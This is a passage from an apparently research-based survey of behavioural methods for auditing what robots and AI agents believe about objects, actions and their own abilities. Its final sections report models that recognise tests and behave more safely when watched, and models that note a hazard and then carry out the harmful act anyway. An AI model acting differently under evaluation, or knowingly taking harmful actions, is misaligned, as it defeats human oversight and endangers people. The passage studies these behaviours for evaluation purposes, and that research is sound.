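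The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals set no time limit. After pressing a button, the agent can act at random until it happens to have taken the right action in the right state as many times as the goal requires. It will eventually do this, so it only needs to know which outcome is more likely.

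Cifuentes points out that the agent could even achieve such a goal without being able to tell, because the goals refer to the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can see it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might do perfectly well without knowing the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

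Both conditions matter for a household robot. Its training probably rewarded it for finishing quickly and for producing results that a camera could confirm. When a mug's lid blocks the robot's view, the theorem covers goals about whether coffee has spilled inside the lid only if the robot does well at those goals anyway.

### What a recovered model leaves open

Even perfect transition probabilities don't always show what causes what. If the tray and the mug always move together after a pull, the probabilities are the same whether the tray carries the mug or the mug drags the tray. Richens and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that an agent can be optimal at every goal in one environment without knowing how things that change at the same moment affect each other. The agent would need that knowledge to adapt if the environment changed, for instance if someone glued the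 mug to the table.

This helps explain why the theorem doesn't conflict with the medical AI example in the first section, where an observer could tell the two possible world models apart only when a second drug changed the environment. Setting new goals in a familiar environment gives an observer much more information than only watching the agent, but it doesn't replace changing the environment.

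Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains enough information to calculate the transition probabilities. They state that this doesn't show the agent uses a world model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. The calculation uses only the policy, so it doesn't need the access to internal activations that probes require, but it also can't show which computation produced the choices.

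This may not matter much on the interpretive reading of belief, but on the other reading the auditor still has to find an internal state behind the choices.

In either case, the evidence comes from goals very unlike everyday requests. A robot could choose between the buttons exactly as someone who expected 0.62 would, yet pull every tray slowly out of habit. Its choices would then reveal an expectation about fast pulls that doesn't affect how it carries the mug to the sink.

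## Testing what embodied agents believe about objects and what they can do with them

An auditor can also learn what a robot expects by moving an object while the robot isn't looking, then seeing where the robot searches for it. This is closer to a household robot's normal work than tests with red and blue buttons. Psychologists have long used such tests with children and animals, and AI researchers have adapted several of them.

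### An object that moves while the agent is away

In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches a character leave an object somewhere and go away. Someone then moves the object, and the child has to say where the character thinks it is. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a version in which the characters were artificial agents. The agents were networks with memory that moved around a maze and could see only the 5 × 5 window of squares around them. Each agent had to visit a subgoal and then go to its favourite of four coloured objects. When it stepped on the subgoal, the four objects had a 10% chance of instantly swapping places.

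The experimenters forced the agent along a path where it saw its favourite object, a blue square, and then left it behind to reach the subgoal. They compared the agent's next move with and without a swap:

reduction = [π(back | no swap) − π(back | swap)] / π(back | no swap)

Here π(back) is the probability that the agent turns back towards the place where it saw the blue square. If that place was within two squares of the subgoal, the agent could see the swap, and π(back) fell sharply. If it was further away, the swap made no difference, and the agent headed for where the blue square had been.

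A visible swap stops the agent from turning back, which shows that turning back depends on where the blue square appears to be and isn't just a habit of going left at the subgoal. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the unchanged policy after an unseen swap a signature of a false belief, but alone it isn't evidence of a belief. A swap outside the window leaves the agent's input exactly as it was, so no system could respond to it on the next move.

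Testing for memory requires a further check, because some agents without memory in the same study explored by following walls, and an agent like that could return to the blue square by accident. An auditor could rule this out by putting the square somewhere else at the start and checking that the agent returns to the new place.

The agent's mistake may also be reasonable. Objects stayed put nine times out of ten in its training mazes, so going back was usually right, and the agents learned to correct themselves later when it was wrong. The test shows where an agent expects the object to be, but not how confident it is.

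An auditor can run the same test on a sealed robot in a real kitchen. They let the robot see the mug on the table, send the robot to another room, move the mug to a shelf and then ask the robot for the mug. Then they repeat the test, but let the robot watch them move the mug.

The main aim of the 2018 study was to train a second network to predict what such agents would do. Its input included the whole maze and the agents' movements, but nothing from inside the agents. It correctly predicted that agents would respond much less to swaps they couldn't see, even when its training had included no swaps. It was less precise about the limits of an agent's vision, and predicted that distant swaps would have some effect.

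### Object permanence, and agents built to fake it

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of view. Several tests for it use Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which agents look for food in set-ups borrowed from research on animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced 300 set-ups covering ten skills, including object permanence. Its designers initially kept the details secret so that nobody could train an agent on the test. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes 900 set-ups in ten levels, with object permanence and working memory at level eight.

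*Articulated Animal AI* (2024) describes a version for agents with limbs. Green food moves behind a wall while the agent watches. A barrier divides the space behind the wall in two, with the food on one side and a hole on the other, so the agent has to remember which way the food went. In harder versions, the food moves faster.

An agent might pass this test without any expectation about hidden food, simply by heading for the end of the wall where it last saw something green. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) addresses this problem with 30 artificial agents of four types, built to try out a set of object-permanence tests. "Fraudster" agents lack object permanence but behave in sophisticated ways that look like it. "Achilles heel" agents have object permanence but are poor at something else that the tests may require.

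This lets researchers check whether a test measures the skill it is meant to measure. If fraudsters pass, the test is too easy to fake, and if Achilles heel agents fail, it may be measuring some other skill. The 2023 version of Animal-AI also supplies agents that move at random and agents that follow hand-written rules. An auditor could run both on any new test before using the test on a robot. If an agent passes by following a simple rule such as "go where the green was", a robot could also pass by following a rule that simple.

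### Agents that see a change and don't take it in

Suppose the auditor moves the mug to the shelf, and the robot passes the shelf but still goes to the table. It may not have updated its belief when it saw the mug, it may have updated it and then forgotten, or it may know where the mug is and have planned badly.

Sinha's *MapShift* presents a benchmark designed to separate memory, belief update and planning. An agent first explores an environment without a task. The tester then makes a controlled change to distances, connections between places, how the environment behaves or what things in it mean. The agent gets tasks that require planning, inference or adaptation only after this change.

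Testing an agent in the same, unchanged environment it explored can understate the benefit of updating its beliefs. In one diagnostic, the advantage of updating was 0.102 in the unchanged environment, 0.304 after a change to which places connect, and 0.724 after a change in meaning. Because the diagnostic is deterministic, these figures are better evidence about where to test agents than about trained agents' ability to update.

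In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied language model agents whose reasoning ignored what they had just observed. The agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. In one example, an agent looking for a knife goes to a surface, receives a description that includes a knife, and concludes that it still needs to find one. The researchers collected 100 such cases.

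To measure what the agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether a key was in a box. They then read the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" before choosing its answer:

β = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

Here ℓ is the score, q is the question, h is the agent's history and ∅ is an empty history. The second bracket removes the agent's general tendency to answer yes or no to that question. Suppose the question is whether there is a knife on the counter. If the scores are 1.0 for yes and 3.0 for no with the history, and 2.0 for yes and 2.5 for no without it, then β is (1.0 − 3.0) − (2.0 − 2.5) = −1.5, so the agent leans towards no. This method needs slightly more than the usual black-box access, because the tester has to see the scores as well as the answer.

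The researchers cut the history short at three points and asked the question at each. Before the agent acted, it favoured neither answer. After it had acted but before it saw the result, it strongly favoured the wrong answer. Seeing the result shifted it only slightly, and it still favoured the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

These cases were selected because the agent ignored the observation, so it is not surprising that the wrong belief survived. The timing is more informative, because the wrong belief appeared when the agent acted, which suggests it came from an expectation about what the action would do.

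When the researchers added a correct description of the scene to the history, the agents gave correct answers and succeeded more often. This fits the idea that the wrong belief had caused the failures. But the description also picked out the relevant fact from a long history, which could have helped in other ways. A stricter test would be to add a false description and see whether the agent acts on it.

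Wang and colleagues then had agents write down what they expected, compare it with what they observed, and write an updated description of the scene. The gains varied a lot. A small model trained by reinforcement learning went from 52.8% to 70.8% on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, another text environment. One set-up with the larger DeepSeek V3.2 gained only 0.7 points on ALFWorld.

An auditor could also use the written description, because the agent reads it again at the next step. If the auditor can intercept the text, they could change the knife's location in the description from the table to a drawer and see whether the agent opens the drawer.

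### "It would move" and "I can lift it"

A robot that can find a crate may not be able to lift it. If a tester virtually pokes one corner of a heavy crate, a good video model should predict that the whole crate moves. This prediction is the same for every robot, as it is with motion maps, because a poke doesn't specify what moved the corner. "I can lift this crate" describes an affordance, so it can be true of one robot and false of another.

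Many robotics researchers use the word "affordance" to mean something closer to instructions for handling an object. The model in *AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) predicts which object to act on, where to touch it, and its shape and position in three dimensions. The model in *Afford-VLA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) marks the region of the image that matters for the task, then passes visual features from that region to the component that chooses actions.

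These predictions show where a robot is likely to take hold of a crate, but they don't estimate whether the lift will work. In AffordanceVLA, the part that makes the predictions receives only the image and the instruction. The readings from the arm go straight to the part that chooses actions. Two crates that look alike will therefore get the same prediction, even if one is empty and the other is full of bricks.

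### Varying how heavy an object looks and how heavy it is

To find out whether a robot expects to be able to lift an object, an auditor can vary the object's appearance and weight independently. For example, a robot that can lift 8 kilograms might be given four open crates of the same size, two that appear to contain bricks and two that appear to contain foam packaging. The auditor has filled one of the brick crates with fake bricks made of painted foam and hidden a steel plate under the packaging in one of the foam crates, so each pair has one crate that weighs 3 kilograms and one that weighs 20. The robot has to move a crate across the room, either by lifting it or by fetching a trolley, which takes longer but always works.

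The auditor first records whether the robot chooses to lift the crate or fetch the trolley. In separate runs, they tell it to start by lifting, and record whether it switches to the trolley when the crate is too heavy. There are four possible outcomes:

| Does the look of the crate change the first choice? | Does the robot switch when the crate is too heavy? | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
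| Yes | Yes | It expects some crates to be too heavy from their look, and revises this when it feels the weight |
| Yes | No | It has an expectation based on looks, but doesn't revise it |
| No | Yes | It doesn't judge weight by looks, and finds out by trying |
| No | No | It follows the same routine whatever the crate looks like or weighs |

The auditor can check the design by comparing how the robot treats the two brick crates before touching them, when their real weight shouldn't make any difference. If it treats them differently, something has revealed the weight, such as a sagging base or a memory of an earlier trial. The first premise then fails, because the two runs differ in more than the auditor intended.

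A robot that fetches the trolley for bricks may have no belief about its own strength. It may have learned from demonstrations that people move bricks on trolleys, or it may prefer not to scratch its gripper. The auditor can check this by fitting an arm that lifts 30 kilograms and letting the robot practise with it on other objects. If the robot now lifts the brick crates, its earlier choice probably depended on how much it could lift. If it still fetches the trolley, the sight of bricks may be triggering that choice directly.

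*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle to 11 models that answer questions about images, varying one factor at a time in simulated scenes and keeping the others fixed. The models tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones. An auditor who had tested them only with fast blue objects and slow green ones might have concluded that they were good at judging speed.

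### Robots that reach for things that aren't there

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for vision-language-action models, many of which complete over 90% of the tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. They edited the scenes and instructions to see what three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, had learned.

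One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot arm went to the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it picked up the salad dressing as usual.

They also moved objects away from their usual positions. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units away, and π0.5 failed completely beyond about 0.4. The arm often went to where the object had been in training. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two never succeeded.

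The evidence doesn't show that the robot falsely believes the bottle is there, although Zhou and colleagues suggest this by describing some of these errors as hallucinations. In the maze, the agent acted differently when it saw the blue square move, so its return to an empty place was a sign of a false belief. Here the bottle was visibly missing, and the arm moved just as it would have with the bottle present. Under the behavioural definition in the section on agents that only output actions, we have no grounds for attributing any belief about the bottle to a robot that acts the same way in both cases.

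If all of a robot's demonstrations end with something in the basket, it may also reach for a missing object because it never learned that doing nothing is an option. To test this, an auditor could train the robot on some tasks where it should stop if an object is missing, then remove an object that was never missing in training. If the robot still reaches for the empty place, this explanation is less likely.

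The sharp cut-off at 0.2 units is also a problem for the fourth premise, that test results hold in actual use. A robot could pass every test with a mug in the middle of the table and behave differently when the mug is near the edge.

### When robustness means that the robot isn't paying attention

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of edit. These affected the camera's position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the noise in the image and the layout of objects. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives results on the same benchmark for a later model, MCF-Proto. These are the success rates for three of the original models and the later one, in per cent:

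| Edit | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 | – |
| Camera | 1.1 | 15.8 | 59.7 | 69.7 |
| Arm's starting position | 4.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 | 66.0 |
| Instruction wording | 26.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Background | 25.3 | 78.5 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 84.0 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 70.4 | 77.1 | 82.1 |

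OpenVLA-OFT appears to cope well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. On one of the four groups of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. They then changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and in the cases they examined, the robot tended to carry on with the original task. OpenVLA-OFT had coped with rewording largely by ignoring the instruction, but not every model can be doing this to the same degree, because OpenVLA lost almost 50 points when the wording changed.

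An auditor therefore needs edits that should change the robot's behaviour as well as edits that shouldn't. If the auditor only rewords the instruction or changes the tablecloth, a robot that ignores both will get a perfect score.

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because moving the camera changes how the picture relates to the movements the arm has to make. A robot may locate the mug exactly and still miss it. MCF-Proto supports this reading. It expresses movements in directions that depend on what the robot sees, instead of directions fixed to the room, and its biggest gains came when the camera or the arm's starting position changed. At least some of the earlier failures probably came more from turning a picture into a movement than from expectations about objects.

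Fei and colleagues tested two layout edits separately, adding distracting objects and moving the target. For five models, including π0, distractors made only a small difference, but moving the target reduced performance a lot. The models could pick out the right object among others, but they seemed to rely on its usual position to do so.

Some models use a second camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell to nearly zero. So an auditor who erases the mug from only one camera's image may wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't respond to mugs, when the robot can still see it from the wrist.

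Later tests compare models more carefully. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures each model against its own score in unedited scenes, so a model that was already poor doesn't look fragile. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares two versions of a model on each of the same 1,506 edited tasks. In one comparison with a changed camera, 31 tasks worked only with the new version and 28 only with the old one, so the totals differ by three even though the outcome changed on 59 tasks. Each version attempted each task only once, so some of those changes may be luck.

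All these benchmarks mainly count successes. An auditor would learn more about the robot's expectations from where its arm goes, as with the missing bottle.

### Asking the agent and watching what it tries

Many agents can answer questions as well as act. If their answers matched their actions, auditors could save a lot of time by asking. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models that take images and text know about the effects of actions, using 8,972 questions based on 29 simulated household activities. In the forward version, a model sees the first image and an ordered list of changes, such as a fridge opening and a tomato going inside, and has to put the later images in order. In the inverse version, it sees the images in order and has to put the changes in order.

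With the shortest sequences, GPT-5 got 84.6% of neighbouring pairs right in the forward version and 86.3% in the inverse version. With the longest sequences, it got 46.9% and 55.3%. People scored between 92% and 98% at every length. Models consistently did better on the inverse version, so an estimate of what they know about actions depends on which version the tester uses.

The models also did better with right-handed actions, and some did worse when the camera's view was unlike a person's. The difference between hands matters for affordances because a robot with two identical grippers has no reason to favour the right one. But the models in *ENACT* only answered questions, so we can't tell from these results whether they would act on their answers.

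In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on choosing actions and on predicting whether an action would succeed. They started with InternVL3-8B, a general model for images and text. They trained one version only on the skills it needed to carry out tasks, and another on further skills, such as predicting success and describing what an action would change. These are the results in ALFRED, a simulated home, in per cent:

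| Training | Chooses the right next step | Predicts correctly whether an action will succeed | Completes the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 68.8 | – |
| Skills for acting only | 98.5 | 63.3 | 74.6 |
| All skills | 98.2 | 96.8 | 83.5 |

Training the model to act made it almost perfect at choosing the next step but slightly worse at predicting success. In a second simulated environment, the version trained only to act chose the correct step 98.0% of the time but predicted success correctly 38.8% of the time. An auditor who asked it about its abilities would have badly misjudged what it could do.

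This doesn't clearly show that the model's answers and actions reflect different expectations. Nobody had trained this version to answer that question, so it may have had the information without being able to report it. The two tests also used different examples. Bang and colleagues had the model take random actions to produce many failures for the prediction data, and an agent that usually chooses well would seldom face those cases.

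Training the model to predict what actions do seemed to help it act. When the researchers left these skills out of training, task success fell by 9.3 points, the largest drop for any skill they removed. The model didn't use these predictions while carrying out tasks, so the training must have improved something that its choices depend on.

In a fairer comparison, the auditor would ask the robot whether it can lift a crate and watch whether it tries to lift that same crate in the same place. Even then, a robot could reasonably say no and try anyway. Suppose it gives itself a 30% chance of success, a failed attempt wastes 5 seconds, and lifting the crate would save the 60 seconds it takes to fetch a trolley. Trying saves 14.5 seconds on average (0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 5), so the robot should try. If a failed attempt wasted 30 seconds, the robot should go straight for the trolley. The auditor therefore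 has to set how much time a failed attempt wastes before treating an attempt as a sign of confidence.

Auditors still need to watch what an agent does, even if it has been trained to report its beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained their maze agents to report where they thought each object was. Agents with a smaller field of view reported more false beliefs, as they should. But the researchers note that the reports didn't influence the agents' movements. The reports and movements came from the same memory, but each could draw on different parts of it. If a robot names the right shelf and then goes to the table, the auditor knows that the network contains the mug's location, but can't assume that the robot will use it to fetch the mug.

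## How far behavioural tests scale, and what they cannot verify

Most tests so far have involved a single mug, crate or maze. An auditor who wants to know what a robot expects throughout a house needs many more tests, and the work soon adds up. Some doubts about the robot's beliefs would remain however many tests the auditor ran.

### How many runs a thorough audit needs

Virtual pokes require fairly few completions. Venkatesh and colleagues used 24 for each point they poked, so poking 100 points in a picture would take 2,400. Each completion shows how every part of the picture moves, so the tester doesn't have to test every pair of objects separately.

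An agent that only outputs actions reveals much less per run, because one button press answers one either-or question. The small world that Richens and colleagues used for their experiment has 20 states and 5 actions, so its table of transition probabilities has up to 2,000 entries (20 × 5 × 20). At 50 questions per entry, an auditor would need up to 100,000 questions.

Each action in that world could lead to at most five states, so an auditor who knew which ones would need only 25,000 questions. The auditor could also halve the remaining range of thresholds with each question, which would find the value where the agent switches buttons among 50 in about six questions and reduce the total to 3,000. This only works if the agent switches just once as the threshold rises.

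These savings are too small for a more realistic world. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe a kitchen, such as whether the tray is wet, the mug is full or the cat is in the room. These features have 1,024 possible combinations, so with five actions the table would have about 5.2 million entries.

Few auditors need the whole table. To learn which features affect how the robot pulls a tray, they could start with one scene and change each feature alone, which takes 11 scenes. But a robot might handle a full mug or a wet tray on its own and fail when it gets both. Testing every pair of changes as well brings the total to 56 scenes, and would still miss a fault that appears only when three features change together.

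Each scene also needs repeated runs, because robots don't always act the same way in the same scene. Suppose a robot succeeds 50% of the time with a mug on the tray, and the auditor wants to know whether removing the mug raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about 390 runs in each condition. Detecting a jump from 50% to 90% would take only about 20. At two minutes a run, 390 runs of each of the 56 scenes would take a month of non-stop work, and 390 runs of all 1,024 combinations would take a year and a half.

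Rare accidents are harder still. If a robot pulls a tray 300 times without a spill, it might still spill 1% of the time, because a robot with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 pulls cleanly:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A robot that carries ten trays a day and spills 1% of them will spill one roughly every ten days. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

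The 1% limit from 300 runs doesn't depend on how many features the kitchen has. If the auditor draws the 300 scenes at random from the robot's ordinary work, the limit applies to the average over all that work, including combinations that never came up in the test. Random sampling therefore takes far fewer runs than testing every combination. However, it measures how often the robot fails and gives little evidence of what it believes. A dangerous combination that occurs on one trip in 1,000 would probably not appear in the sample.

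### What simulation saves and what errors it adds

A simulator can replace a broken mug for free and run many tests at once. With 1,000 copies running in parallel at normal speed, the year and a half of tests would take about 13 hours. *RoboScope Kit* (2026), which describes software for testing robot policies, notes that simulation allows comparisons on a scale that physical trials can't match. The software records the list of episodes, the software versions and the hardware for every run, since two results are comparable only if both robots faced the same episodes under the same rules.

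More runs reduce the error due to chance, but not errors in the simulator. *RoboColiseum* (2026) warns that physically plausible settings don't guarantee that simulated tasks turn out as they would in reality. Checking this requires running the same task on a real robot and in the simulator.

Designers may also have to work around a simulator's faults. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) had general-purpose AI models control a simulated robot arm by calling skills such as "pick" and "pour". The arm sometimes failed to put an object down for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the motion planner finding no suitable path. For a few receptacles, such as sinks and a fridge, the test program then placed the object itself, which happened in 398 of 3,800 episodes. This is reasonable in a study of what the models choose to do, but the same data would overstate how well the arm puts things down.

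Some researchers replace the hand-built simulator with a video model that generates what the robot would see after each action. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) reports that this approach tended to underestimate how well policies did with actions like those in the video model's training data and to overestimate how well they did with unfamiliar ones.

This is a particular problem for an auditor who compares an original scene with an edited one. A simulator's errors cancel out if they are the same in both scenes, but here they can go in opposite directions. Suppose an edit leads a robot into unfamiliar movements and its real success rate falls from 80% to 40%. If the generated videos show success rates of 70% and 50%, the auditor sees a drop half as large as the real one.

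According to *RoboWorld* (2026), visual faults can corrupt long generated runs, and they affect the results when another model scores the video only as a success or a failure. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated world.

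Simulation is therefore safest for tests of a robot's first reaction. If the auditor erases the mug and records only the next movement, the image has to be convincing, but the simulator doesn't have to model what happens afterwards. For longer tests, the auditor can search for large effects in simulation and repeat the surprising ones on the real robot, where about 20 runs per condition may be enough.

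### Two beliefs that fit the same records

People who call an attributed belief unverifiable can mean different things. They may mean that it is underdetermined, which happens when several sets of beliefs fit everything the agent has done. The medical AI from the first section shows how this can happen.

The example, from Bellot and colleagues, has five equally common types of patient and two treatments, here called A and B. The observer can see each patient's blood pressure, treatment and outcome, but not their type. The AI has learned exactly what the records show. It must then choose a treatment for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that only types 1 and 4 have naturally. The table shows which patients recover in the records, and which would recover with the second drug under two possible internal models.

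| Patient type | Records, A | Records, B | Model 1, A | Model 1, B | Model 2, A | Model 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share who recover | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the records exactly. With the second drug, an AI that follows model 1 expects 20% of patients to recover on A and 80% on B, so it chooses B. An AI that follows model 2 expects 80% to recover on A and 40% on B, so it chooses A. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change. The records contain no patients of types 2, 3 or 5 at the blood pressure the drug gives them, so an AI could expect any outcome for those patients and still match the records.

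The records still limit how much the AI can expect A and B to differ. B helps types 1 and 4 at the fixed blood pressure, so the AI must expect B to help at least 40% of patients. A doesn't help type 1, so the AI can expect A to help at most 80%. The AI can therefore expect B to be at most 40 percentage points worse than A. By the same reasoning, it can expect B to be at most 80 points better.

Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of these limits. An observer can sometimes rule out a choice, and this is more likely when the fixed value was already common in the records. The limits get wider under more realistic assumptions. In their example, B could be 55 points worse if the AI's beliefs match the records only approximately. It could be 64 points worse if the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure for at least 90% of the patients who are well by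 that measure.

Instead of relying on records, an auditor can give the AI a simulated patient who takes the second drug and see which treatment it picks. If it picks A, model 1 is wrong. An auditor can also glue the mug to the tray, or to the table, and see how a robot adapts. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits tighten when the observer has data from other altered environments in which the AI's beliefs are accurate.

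Behavioural tests work for any intervention the auditor runs, although a single choice reveals only which treatment the AI expects to do better, not by how much. Many other interventions remain untested. If the auditor can leave each of ten features alone or fix it at either of two values, there are 59,049 possible combinations. The auditor may also not know how the AI's environment has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows some part of its environment has changed, but an observer has no information about how, the observer cannot rule out any choice the AI might make, however much of its past behaviour they have seen.

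How much this matters depends on the claim. If a manufacturer says its robot carries full mugs safely across dry floors, two world models that differ only about flooded kitchens are equally good for checking the claim. On the interpretive reading of belief, there may be no further fact about which of them the robot holds. But if the manufacturer says the robot understands how mugs and trays move, the claim covers flooded kitchens too, and the auditor can't confirm it by testing the robot only in dry ones.

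For some beliefs, an AI's past behaviour puts no useful limit on what it might believe. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an AI expects that a patient would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different social group. Any behaviour is consistent with the AI expecting this, so an observer could never conclude from its decisions alone that it intended to be unfair.

### No record of what the agent really believes

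Even if only one explanation fits the test results, the auditor can't look up whether it is right. The robot described earlier seems to expect the mug to stay upright in 85% of fast pulls, when the real figure is 62%. Either the robot is wrong about the mug, or the auditor has misjudged what the robot expects. More trials with real mugs can't settle which, because they only measure how often mugs stay upright.

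Researchers can partly address this by testing the method on agents whose beliefs they already know, as Reddy and colleagues did with a simulated user and Wu and colleagues did with a simulated animal. Wu and colleagues could tell that their estimates were off only because they knew what the simulated animal believed.

Anyone who repeated the experiment by Richens and colleagues could also compare the recovered probabilities with each agent's own table. This would directly test whether the method recovers an agent's mistakes, with almost no extra work.

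With a trained network, researchers control the data but not what the network learns from it. They could train some robots in a simulator where mugs never fall off trays, and others in an accurate simulator that rewards speed so highly that occasional spills don't matter. Both groups would pull loaded trays fast, but for different reasons. An auditor would then try to tell the groups apart without knowing how each robot was trained. A method that reported a false belief about mugs in both groups would fail the test.

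Developers know what evidence they gave an agent in training, but they still have to infer what it learned from that evidence, as DeepMind's key-collecting agent showed. A robot trained with mugs that never fall may have learned to ignore whatever is on the tray, without expecting anything in particular of mugs.

Planted beliefs may also be easier to find than mistakes that arise by accident. Each robot must be trained separately, so the sample is likely to be small. An auditor who correctly identified the belief in all ten planted cases could still be using a method that misses 26% of planted beliefs in general.

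The same approach can test methods for detecting other hidden traits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a language model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They therefore knew what a good detection method should find.

### Edits and tests that an agent can recognise

An attribution that is correct for the test can still mislead the owner if the robot behaves differently in ordinary use. The fourth premise rules this out by assuming that what the auditor finds in a test also holds in ordinary use.

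The edit itself may cause a change in behaviour. A robot may slow down because an erased mug has left a blurred patch, which it will never meet in a real kitchen. The auditor can check for this with a sham edit, such as using the same program to erase and repaint a bare part of the table. If the robot slows down after that too, the blur is probably the cause. If it behaves normally, the blur is less likely to be the cause, but it isn't ruled out, because a bare patch of table may be easier to repaint convincingly than the space where a mug stood.

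Another possible cause is that the agent recognises the test. Most of the evidence for this comes from language models. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use much better than chance, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports.

Models that recognise a test may not mention it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights and found in each an internal signal that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet when another AI model read each model's answers to 1,000 test questions, it found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of them. The test questions and conversations also differed in subject and style, so the signal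 may partly reflect those differences.

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percent depending on whether they appeared to be observed. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

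Other experiments found larger effects in particular cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic altered the activations of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less inclined to say that it was being tested. The altered model was sometimes more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

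### Test recognition in models that control a robot

Alt's study provides some evidence about embodied agents. It includes eleven tasks in which an ordinary request would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, an operator asks the robot to light a candle that stands just below a cotton curtain. The study tested six models on each task in six formats, from a written question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. Information about the danger was available in every format.

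The models often suspected a test when they met such a hazard without any lead-up, so Alt put one or two harmless jobs before each dangerous one to make it look like part of a normal shift. The models' visible reasoning still showed suspicion in 19% of the dangerous episodes when they gave a single answer, and in 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. The real rates may be higher, because Alt could read the full reasoning of only three of the six models.

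Models tended to behave more safely when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which expressed suspicion most often, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Alt points out that if this holds more widely, tests in simulation will make robots look safer than they are.

The test format may explain most of that gap. DeepSeek suspected a test most often in a written chat format, where it hardly ever acted unsafely anyway. Based on Alt's figures for each format, the rates would still have been about 28% and 37% if suspicion had made no difference within any format. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that the right response might be to refuse, but then poured bleach into acid as instructed.

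The format of the test had a much clearer effect. Across the six models, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 14% in the written questions about an imaginary robot to 47% with the simulated arm. DeepSeek's share rose from 2% to 80%. It refused to light the candle in all ten written chats and lit it in all ten episodes with the arm. The written description gave the curtain's height above the candle, whereas with the arm the model had to judge it from camera images, so perception may explain part of this difference. It can't explain all of the unsafe episodes, because in 73% of them the models had pointed out the hazard before they acted. An auditor who used only the written chats would have seen that DeepSeek recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that it would not light the candle.

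The increase came entirely from the three models with public weights. The other three, with private weights, showed no measurable increase. A change of format can therefore make a test result useless for one system and hardly matter for another, so the auditor has to check each system separately.

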